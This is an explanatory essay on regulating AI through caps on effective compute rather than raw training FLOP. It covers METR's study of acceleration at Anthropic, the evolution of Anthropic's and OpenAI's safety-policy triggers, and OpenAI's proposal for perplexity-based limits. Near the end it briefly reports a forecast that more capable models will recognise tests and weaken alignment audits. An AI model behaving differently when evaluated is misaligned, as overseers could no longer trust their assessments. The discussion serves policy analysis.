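# Capping effective compute instead of raw training compute

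## What a cap on raw training compute fails to limit

A compute cap is a proposed rule for slowing or bounding the development of artificial intelligence. It limits how much arithmetic a developer may use to train a model. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's raw training compute is the number of FLOP that the chips performed to train it, with no adjustment for how well the developer used those operations. A cap on raw compute appeals to regulators because anyone who knows how many chips a developer ran, how fast and for how long can estimate the total, even before anybody knows what the finished model can do.

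Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations. Some proposals would therefore count effective compute, which is the raw training compute that a fixed reference recipe (a frozen architecture, dataset and training method) would have needed to match a model's measured performance. There appears to be no binding cap on effective compute yet. The case for one depends on how much capability growth a raw cap fails to limit, and on how fast that share is increasing.

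Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a large body of text. In post-training, developers shape it for reasoning, using tools and following instructions, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Both stages use FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates pre-training FLOP as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the text. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate doesn't account for the quality of the text or the architecture, so two developers can use the same amount of FLOP and end up with models of different ability.

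Under a cap on raw training compute, a developer can still gain capability in several ways:

- Better algorithms, such as an improved architecture or optimiser, let a model learn more from each operation.
- Better data has a similar effect, whether developers filter out poor text or add synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote.
- Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, so the new model picks up abilities that an earlier and larger training run paid for.
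- Post-training can add skill at reasoning, coding or tool use while the pre-training run stays the same size.
- Inference compute, the operations a finished model spends in use, raises performance when the model reasons for longer before it answers, and none of it is training.

A cap could cover some of this by counting, for instance, post-training FLOP or the FLOP used to generate synthetic data. A cap on pre-training alone would miss much recent progress. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. The report attributes this to reasoning models, which developers post-train to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Those gains depend on the last two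 items in the list.

### Level caps and growth caps

A cap can be a level cap, which fixes a ceiling such as 10²⁶ FLOP per model, or a growth cap, which lets the ceiling rise by a set factor each year. A growth cap slows the largest developers without stopping them.

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a growth cap lets raw training compute double each year and that efficiency triples each year, so each FLOP does the work of three a year earlier. The efficiency multiplier is effective compute divided by raw training compute, and it starts at 1. The table shows each quantity relative to its starting value for a developer who trains at the cap every year.

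| Years elapsed | Raw compute, growth cap | Efficiency multiplier | Effective compute, growth cap | Effective compute, level cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 216 | 27 |

Under the growth cap, effective compute grows 6x a year. After three years, a developer that has complied throughout has 8x the raw compute and 216x the effective compute. If the regulator froze the ceiling instead, effective compute would still grow 27x over the same period. To keep effective compute from more than doubling each year, the regulator would have to cut the raw ceiling by a third every year, to about 30% of its original level after three years.

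The result is very sensitive to the assumed efficiency rate. If efficiency only doubles each year, effective compute under the growth cap rises 64x in three years; if it grows fivefold, the figure is 1,000x. (None of this means that the model becomes 216 or 1,000 times as capable. Effective compute is still an amount of compute, and the return on each extra unit of it shrinks.)

### METR's study of Anthropic

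Some of the most direct evidence of how far capability can outpace training compute in practice comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what its staff could see (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures in many domains, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, the company's spending on AI agents over time, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

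METR measured capability on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the speedup was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

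METR ruled out only faster growth in compute as the explanation for the faster progress. Anthropic's training compute may well have kept growing throughout, and that growth presumably produced part of the progress both before and after October 2025. Still, on METR's account, a cap that merely held Anthropic to its earlier rate of compute growth would not have prevented the acceleration. A stricter cap would have reduced progress, but the headline findings are not enough to work out by how much.

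As a rough conversion, suppose that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same number of index points, and that effective compute was growing 6x a year before October 2025, as in the table. Progress at 1.9 times that pace then corresponds to growth of 6^1.9, or about 30x a year. With raw compute still doubling each year, the efficiency multiplier would have to grow about 15x a year instead of 3x. Neither assumption comes from METR, whose 1.9 is a ratio between two slopes on an index, and longer reasoning at inference could account for part of the difference. Still, an acceleration of this size would matter a great deal to anyone who had set a raw cap assuming steady efficiency gains.

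METR thinks that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research probably causes most of the acceleration today, though it also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimates the AI share at around 80% but warns that the number is very uncertain. Staff told METR that the models mostly assist researchers and do not yet replace them. In informal Slack polls, employees put their own speed-up at as much as 12x. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as a company's rate of progress. If METR is right about the main cause, most of the acceleration comes from AI research assistants, which run on inference compute that a cap on training compute does not count.

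The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. METR considered more than the index and judges that capability on well-specified tasks is improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The index may exaggerate the broader improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. The 1.9 could also be too low, since growth on the index has at times understated growth in real-world impact, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary.

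The estimated acceleration also depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. The technical document accompanying Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model reported an acceleration of 1.7x, and METR got a higher number because it added newer, unreleased models. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models make that hard to argue, but outsiders cannot score them independently.

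Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and METR states that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. METR says much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for such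 work, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models.

The finding about training compute is the considered opinion of a well-placed outside reviewer about one company, and readers have to take much of it on trust. It is decent evidence that capability growth can speed up without a matching change in the growth of training compute, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be at another developer or under a cap that constrained training.

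### Whether a raw cap would slow the discovery of better algorithms

Researchers find better algorithms partly by training models to see what works, so a shortage of compute could slow the discovery of efficiency gains as well as the training runs that use them. The table above holds the efficiency rate constant regardless of the cap, so it may understate how much a raw cap would limit.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute was used to develop each one. About half would have been possible even under very strict caps, such as a limit on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone would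 be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Barnett assumes that the compute a team used is a fair guide to the compute the idea required. A team may have used a thousand chips only because it had them, in which case the catalogue understates how much innovation would remain possible under a cap. The catalogue could also overstate this, because it counts minor and major innovations equally, and half of the innovations need not mean half of the efficiency gain. An idea that looks good in a small experiment may fail at scale, and a developer under a strict cap could not run the large test needed to find out. Barnett also found that, among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute requirement doubled each year. If that continues, a fixed cap would exclude a growing share of new ideas.

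*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, November 2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human would need) that an AI model completes at a given success rate. In the paper's theoretical model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress itself depends on investment in compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper derives from this that their growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

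The two views give very different forecasts for the same cap. At the rates assumed earlier, raw compute doubles and efficiency triples each year, so effective compute grows 216x in three years. Suppose a cap on growth lengthens the doubling time of raw compute from one year to two, so that raw compute grows about 1.4x a year. If efficiency still triples each year, effective compute grows about 76x over the same three years. If efficiency growth slows in proportion to compute growth, efficiency improves only about 1.7x a year and effective compute grows about 15x. On the proportional view, then, capping raw compute largely achieves the slowdown in effective compute that critics say it cannot.

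However, the compute-slowdown model behind the proportional view makes a strong assumption, that software improvements cannot feed on themselves without more compute. METR's study gives some reason to doubt this. METR's staff had expected to find a marked acceleration surprising. Because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, they reasoned, it would probably take a remarkable increase in some other input, according to the summary in uncutnews.ch. They came to think that the acceleration had happened and that AI labour was probably the main cause. They also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would block further progress over the next 12 months, though their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and they were not confident in it. The study does not refute the model, because it used a different measure of capability and covered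 a single year at a company with no cap on its compute, and the AI labour itself used compute.

The slowdown model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applies when a developer, or an industry, has less compute to invest overall. A cap on the size of each training run does not reduce that total. The developer keeps its chips, and can use whatever compute it cannot put into one larger run for thousands of small experiments, or for AI agents that help to design them. Under such a cap, Barnett's catalogue is probably the better guide, and efficiency could even improve faster than before. To get the slowdown in the model, a regulator would also have to limit the compute available for experiments and for AI research assistants.

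## What effective compute means and how companies have used it

A model's effective compute depends on which training recipe researchers use as the baseline and how they measure performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss", where the baseline is GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and the measure is test loss.

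The simplest measure to work with is held-out loss, a model's average error in predicting text that was absent from its training data. A lower loss means better predictions. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Fix the reference recipe. A company or a regulator chooses it once and doesn't change it afterwards.
2. Fit the recipe's scaling law, a curve that gives loss as a function of training compute. Researchers train several models of different sizes with the recipe and find the curve that best matches their losses. A common form is L(C) = E + A·C^(−a), where C is the training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the loss.
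3. Measure the new model's loss on the same held-out text. Call it M.
4. Find the compute at which the curve gives a loss of M. Rearranging the formula gives C = (A / (M − E))^(1/a).

This last C is the new model's effective compute, and dividing it by the raw compute gives the efficiency multiplier.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. Text is partly unpredictable (nobody can always guess the next word of a novel), so some error remains however much compute a developer uses. No model has brought its loss down to E, so researchers estimate it from how the loss curve flattens as models grow.

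The exponent a describes how quickly the loss above E falls with compute. If a is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes about 11% of that loss, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute. If a is 0.04, halving it takes about 34 million times as much. The constant A sets the height of the curve and cancels out of the example below.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a developer trains a new model with 10²⁵ FLOP. With that much compute, the reference recipe would have reached a loss 0.400 above E, and the new model's loss is 0.356 above E. The multiplier is therefore (0.400 / 0.356)^(1/a). With a = 0.05, this is 1.124²⁰, or about 10, so the model's effective compute is about 10²⁶ FLOP.

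The table shows how the multiplier changes if another team fits the reference curve and gets a slightly different result. The last column shows how much raw compute the developer could use under a cap of 10²⁶ effective FLOP, assuming the multiplier stays the same for a somewhat smaller run.

| Fitted curve | Reference loss above E | New model's loss above E | a | Multiplier | Raw FLOP allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
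| Original fit | 0.400 | 0.356 | 0.05 | about 10 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Lower exponent | 0.400 | 0.356 | 0.04 | about 18 | 5.4 × 10²⁴ |
| E set 0.1 higher | 0.300 | 0.256 | 0.05 | about 24 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

All three rows use the same new model and loss. Only the estimate of the reference curve changes, but the developer's allowance falls by more than half. This happens because the formula raises the ratio of the two losses to the power 1/a, which is 20 or 25 because a is small, and so magnifies any error in the ratio. Errors in measuring the new model's loss are magnified too. If that loss is off by 0.005 in either direction, the original fit gives a multiplier anywhere from about 8 to about 14.

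The table exaggerates the effect of errors in E and a because it changes each separately. In a real fit, the two errors partly offset each other, because a curve with a higher floor has to fall towards it more steeply to pass through the same data. If the team that sets E 0.1 higher also raises a to about 0.067, which keeps the slope at 10²⁵ FLOP unchanged, the multiplier is about 11 instead of 24.

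This helps most when the new model is close to the models used to fit the curve. When the original fit gives a multiplier of 1,000, the alternative fit gives about 1,600. Under a cap with a frozen reference recipe, the gap between the fits would grow, because each year's models would be further from the runs that produced the curve.

### The first triggers, in 2023

Companies first used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2023) did so in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules that took effect on 19 September 2023. The company committed to running these tests after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and better tools.

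Anthropic combined the 4x testing interval with a safety buffer. It aimed to make its tests sensitive enough that a model would fail them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. A model that only just passed one round of tests would then have at most about two-thirds of the dangerous level of effective compute by the next round. Effective compute set the timing of the tests, but whether training could continue depended on the results. Anthropic committed to pausing training if a model failed and the stronger safeguards weren't ready.

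Anthropic defined effective compute as "roughly the amount of compute it would have taken to train a ..." without improvements to pre-training or fine-tuning techniques. In practice, Anthropic would track measures of capability such as loss on a test set. This definition follows the four-step calculation but leaves out most of the steps. Anthropic didn't specify which techniques counted as the baseline, and it gave no curve and no values for E or a.

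Three months later, OpenAI published its own plan for tracking catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under it, OpenAI would run evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. As the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen pointed out, OpenAI did not define effective compute. Without a definition, nobody could tell whether a 2x trigger was twice as strict as a 4x trigger. Two companies that measured the same improvement on different text, or against different baselines, could get answers that differed by more than a factor of two.

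### The case of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it reported that the model improved on Claude 3 Opus but did not reach the 4x threshold that would require the full evaluation protocol. It also reported results from an internal test of agentic coding, in which a model carries out many steps of programming work by itself. The model had to fix a bug or add a feature in an open-source codebase, given a plain-language description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus.

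Coding ability of this kind matters for several of the risks Anthropic was testing for, so it is awkward that such a large gain fell below the trigger. Post-training may explain this. If Anthropic measured effective compute mainly by loss, better training in using tools or working through long tasks could have raised the coding score without raising the measured effective compute. The three-month rule was meant to catch such gains, and Anthropic (2026) lists a published overview of capability assessments for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model was tested.

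The measurement may also have been accurate and the threshold too coarse. With a = 0.05, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss above E by only about 7%. The formula doesn't predict how many more bugs a model will fix as a result. Scores on a particular task can climb steeply over a fairly small range of compute, so a model could go from 38% to 64% well within a 4x interval. After the release, some commentators suggested that Anthropic could predict benchmark scores in advance and reconsider the threshold if a model beat the prediction by, say, 10%.

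Commentators also disagreed about how Anthropic was doing the sum, since the company had published no detailed method. The disagreement concerned overtrained models. For a given amount of compute there is a roughly ideal balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads, often put at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers frequently train a smaller model on much more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run. This uses more compute than the same loss strictly requires. Consider three models, with FLOP estimated as six times parameters times tokens:

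| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Raw FLOP | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | baseline |
| B (overtrained) | 33 billion | 18 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | about the same as A |
| C | 300 billion | 6 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | much better |

One method is to multiply raw FLOP by a fixed factor for the architecture. If all three models share an architecture, B has three times the effective compute of A, and C has nine times as much as A. The other method is to solve for compute from the measured loss, as in the four steps above. With this method, B has the same effective compute as A, and C has nine times as much.

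Suppose the developer tests B because three months have passed, and uses it as the new baseline. Under the fixed-factor method, C is 3x above B and does not trigger an evaluation. Under the loss method, C is 9x above B, more than double the threshold. Both methods are reasonable for some purposes, and the 2023 definition is loose enough to allow either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost less to use than Claude 3 Opus, so it may be a smaller model trained for longer, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

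### Larsen's objections to "effective FLOP"

Larsen made a broader case against the term "effective compute", crediting conversations with the forecaster Eli Lifland. He probably wrote his post between May and October 2024, since a reply under it refers to Google DeepMind's safety policy, which came out in May, and he quotes Anthropic's original definition, which the company replaced in October.

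His main complaint was that people who talk about effective FLOP rarely specify the benchmark, the scale or the date of the baseline, although the number depends on all three. Prompting a model to reason step by step, or giving it software tools, can improve its performance on real tasks without making it better at predicting text. A measure based on loss would then show no progress, while on a benchmark of difficult questions the same change might be equivalent to multiplying the original compute several times. The multiplier between two training methods can also change with model size, so a figure measured on small models may not hold for large ones. He thought the idea would become even harder to apply if developers built systems that were better at reasoning but worse at recalling facts, because one number would have to represent both abilities.

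Larsen proposed using benchmark scores directly. A company could promise to run its thorough evaluations after every 5% improvement on some simple test, instead of after "every 2x effective FLOP". He suggested MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GAIA (tasks for AI assistants). Anyone could understand such a rule, and the test would cost little to run.

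He acknowledged that a developer can game a benchmark more easily than a count of operations. But effective compute depends on a benchmark too, so a developer could make a model do badly on the chosen test and then claim that effective compute had not grown.

Larsen's argument is persuasive for testing triggers, the purpose he had in mind. A trigger only has to detect that a model has become noticeably better than the previous one, and converting that improvement into FLOP adds a source of error without adding information.

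A measure used for a cap has to meet more requirements. Benchmark scores stop at 100%, and a five-point gain from 40% is not equivalent to one from 90%, so the rule would need new tests as models improved. A developer also needs to know before training how large a run may be. If it has a reliable estimate of its multiplier, it can convert a limit in effective FLOP into a raw allowance, as in the table above. A limit of "no more than 85% on GPQA" gives far less guidance about how many chips to book.

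### Anthropic's revised definition

Anthropic rewrote the definition in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective 15 October 2024. This version required a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. A model counted as notably more capable if it showed an increase of 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in areas relevant to risk. A K-fold increase meant an improvement over a baseline model equal to what Anthropic would get by multiplying the baseline's training compute by K.

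This addressed some of Larsen's objections, though Anthropic may not have been responding to them. Anthropic now stated a baseline, which moved forward with each comprehensive assessment. It also planned to measure performance during pre-training on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, which should relate more closely to dangerous capabilities than loss on general text does. It didn't publish the datasets or their weights.

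The measure still excluded post-training, for which Anthropic had no metric. Instead, the company required an assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. It also dropped the 6x buffer, saying that the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure and that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer.

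Version 2.0 also contained a rule that was closer to a cap than the 4x trigger. If an existing model needed Anthropic's stronger security standard, ASL-3, and the company had not yet put it in place, Anthropic committed not to train any other model with comparable or greater capabilities, defined as at least as much effective compute as the first. Staff would monitor the new model during pre-training and pause when it matched the first. If a model was just below a danger threshold, a senior officer could also limit further training to less than a 4x increase. These ceilings were stated in effective compute, but they were conditional and self-imposed, and would end as soon as the safeguards were ready.

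Anthropic also used effective compute to measure the speed of progress. One of its danger thresholds was an AI system that could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". The company estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024, the product of 4.2x from more raw compute, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from post-training. At that rate, two years of progress in one year would be 35 squared, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000x.

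The post-training factor was an informal estimate, but it greatly affects the results. Without it, the annual rate is about 12x and the threshold falls to about 140x, so the uncertainty about what to count is larger here than the errors in the worked example.

### What replaced the triggers

Anthropic warned in 2024 that effective compute was a fairly new concept and that the company might replace it with another metric similar in spirit. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the 4x trigger and its definition. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions them only in the changelog at the end. Anthropic most likely removed them in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy.

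| Version | Effective date | Change relevant to effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Tests after every 4x increase, with a 6x buffer |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 4x trigger kept with a new definition; buffer dropped |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Faster "effective scaling" becomes a separate danger threshold |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 4x trigger and definition unchanged |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite; regular Risk Reports introduced |
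| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Research threshold clarified as double the rate of progress in overall capabilities |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No relevant change listed |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rules for reports on individual models refined |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No effective-compute trigger; "effective scaleup" appears in an explanatory footnote |

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

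No number defines "significantly", so the company can count post-training gains and anything else the 4x trigger would have missed, but the decision also depends on the company's judgement. This reduces accountability less than it seems to, because outsiders could never have calculated the old figure.

Anthropic's policy still uses effective compute to explain its threshold for automated AI research, which includes a doubling in the rate of progress in overall capabilities. Anthropic's example starts from a baseline of 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, for a 9x effective scaleup. Because the gains multiply, doubling the rate of progress would mean roughly 81x in the same period. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 is close to the doubling in the policy, but the threshold has other conditions, including that AI research automation is a plausible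 cause of much of the increase.

It is less clear what became of OpenAI's 2x trigger. The company issued a second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the new version for including little about the evaluations themselves and referred readers to the reports OpenAI publishes with each model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023.

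OpenAI has recently based its decisions on what its models can do. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it placed its Astra model in the Critical category for cybersecurity because Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, organises safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. But four days later, OpenAI proposed common limits based on perplexity, a restatement of held-out loss, which brought a measure close to loss-based effective compute back into the discussion.

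### Whether regulators should use it

Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 not to use effective compute for the time being. They were writing about thresholds that trigger scrutiny, such as a duty to notify the government, and thought raw training compute worked better as a first filter. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how many FLOP it will use, but it learns its model's effective compute only afterwards, and forecasts of performance are unreliable.

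They also saw a difficult choice between basing the measure on loss and basing it on benchmarks. Loss changes smoothly with compute and is fairly easy to measure, but it may not reflect what a model can do in the world. Benchmarks come closer to measuring the capabilities that cause concern, but scores can jump suddenly and depend on when the model is tested and which prompting techniques the tester allows.

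A company that publishes both its raw and its effective compute also reveals how efficient its methods are, because anyone can divide the second by the first. Heim and Koessler worried that this would intensify competition. Anthropic redacted details of METR's study on the grounds that they could accelerate other developers, which suggests that companies take the same concern seriously.

They saw fewer difficulties with internal use, because a company has access to its own models, data and training records. The testing triggers of 2023 fit that advice. They also thought further research might eventually make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, an imperfect but standard figure calculated from an agreed set of benchmarks.

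One of their arguments, that effective compute based on loss is only as good a guide to risk as training compute, is weaker for a cap that lasts several years. It is reasonable for models built at about the same time with similar methods. But as training becomes more efficient, a fixed cap on raw compute allows models with lower and lower loss, while a fixed cap on loss-based effective compute keeps the lowest allowed loss the same.

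A commenter on Larsen's post asked why anyone would bother with effective FLOP when the number of actual FLOP is a relatively simple matter of fact. The reply was that thresholds should track risk as closely as possible, and a raw count stops doing that after a large algorithmic improvement.

The best reason to want an adjusted measure is to follow capability, but that is not quite the same as following risk. Heim and Koessler point out that a given level of capability can become less dangerous as defences improve, or more dangerous if more people want to misuse it. In their view, efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how quickly a regulator might need to lower a raw-compute threshold to keep risk constant.

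The effect of an error in the number also depends on how the number is used. If a scrutiny threshold is off by a factor of two, some developers file an unnecessary report and others temporarily avoid a review. Under a cap, the same error determines whether a developer may train a model at all. In the worked example, the developer could have used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP under one team's curve and 4.2 × 10²⁴ under another's.

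## Measuring effective compute by prediction loss

In the worked example above, a small change in the fitted curve cut the developer's allowance by more than half. A regulator could avoid such disputes by stating the cap in loss. On the reference curve, each amount of training compute corresponds to exactly one loss, and more compute always gives a lower loss. Once the regulator has fixed the curve, a maximum effective compute is therefore equivalent to a minimum loss. If E in that example were 0.500, a cap of 10²⁶ effective FLOP would mean that no model may reach a loss below 0.856. An inspector could check compliance by measuring the model's loss, without knowing E, A or a.

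A cap based on prediction loss automatically accounts for improvements in pre-training. A better architecture, optimiser or dataset lowers the loss reached with a given number of FLOP, so the developer hits the cap after fewer FLOP. If the cap is 10²⁶ effective FLOP, a recipe ten times as efficient as the reference reaches it with 10²⁵ raw FLOP, and one a hundred times as efficient reaches it with 10²⁴. Nobody has to identify the improvement or estimate its size, and the developer doesn't have to disclose it.

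In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a small company that trains coding models, measured the loss of its own models and several openly available ones on private code that it had kept out of its training data. One Magic model, trained with about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, had the same loss to three decimal places as DeepSeek V4 Pro, trained with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap on raw training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked the DeepSeek run and allowed Magic's, while a cap on loss would have treated them alike. Magic has a commercial interest in this result. It had another company check the scores of the openly available models, but nobody outside the company seems to have checked the scores of Magic's own models.

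### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to agree on common limits. Perplexity is the exponential of held-out loss, so the "log-perplexity" that OpenAI reports is the loss itself. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

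Pachocki thinks that a model's hard-to-predict abilities come mostly from pre-training, and that the loss describes progress in that stage remarkably well. Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out the model's latent abilities.

OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed, held-out snapshot. The table lists the values in the post, with perplexity calculated assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

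| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | New results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and results began to arrive one after another once it upgraded to the model at 0.76. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in pre-training research as soon as 2027. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, described the resulting loop, in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss are better at producing clever ideas. OpenAI's losses fell much faster in 2026. Pachocki attributes most of that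 to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

He expects alignment to improve too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. At 0.68 to 0.70, he expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well, and models to recognise more often when they are being tested. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses one. He also wants them to test each other's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

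The proposed limits would add to these norms. Developers would commit not to pass a certain point, set by "perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would set later limits in the same way.

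Pachocki gave no number for the first limit. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is his forecast of where new abilities will appear, although a developer who took the forecast seriously would presumably want the limit above that window. He also set no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would measure the milestone and who would verify it, according to a Reuters report relayed in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). For now, the post is an invitation to negotiate, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has endorsed it.

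Pachocki himself named four difficulties: losses are hard to compare between developers, they do not correspond to any task people care about, they do not reflect progress outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low they can go.

### Comparing one developer with another

Developers use different tokenizers, which split text into tokens drawn from a fixed vocabulary of word fragments. Loss is an average per token, and a short token is usually easier to predict than a long one. One developer's model can therefore have a lower loss than another's simply because its tokens are shorter.

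Suppose two models predict the same one-million-byte file (a byte is roughly one character of English text or code). Their losses are in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | about 285,700 |
| Total loss over the file (nats) | 205,000 | about 214,300 |
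| Bits per byte | 0.296 | 0.309 |

Model B has the lower loss per token, but it makes more predictions, so its total loss over the file is larger. If a cap prohibited losses below 0.80 nats per token, B would break it and A would comply, although A is the better predictor.

Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token fixes this. Bits per byte equals the loss per token divided by the number of bytes per token and by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. For A, this is 0.82 / (4 × 0.693) = 0.296. The calculation requires only the loss and a count of tokens, so it adds almost no work.

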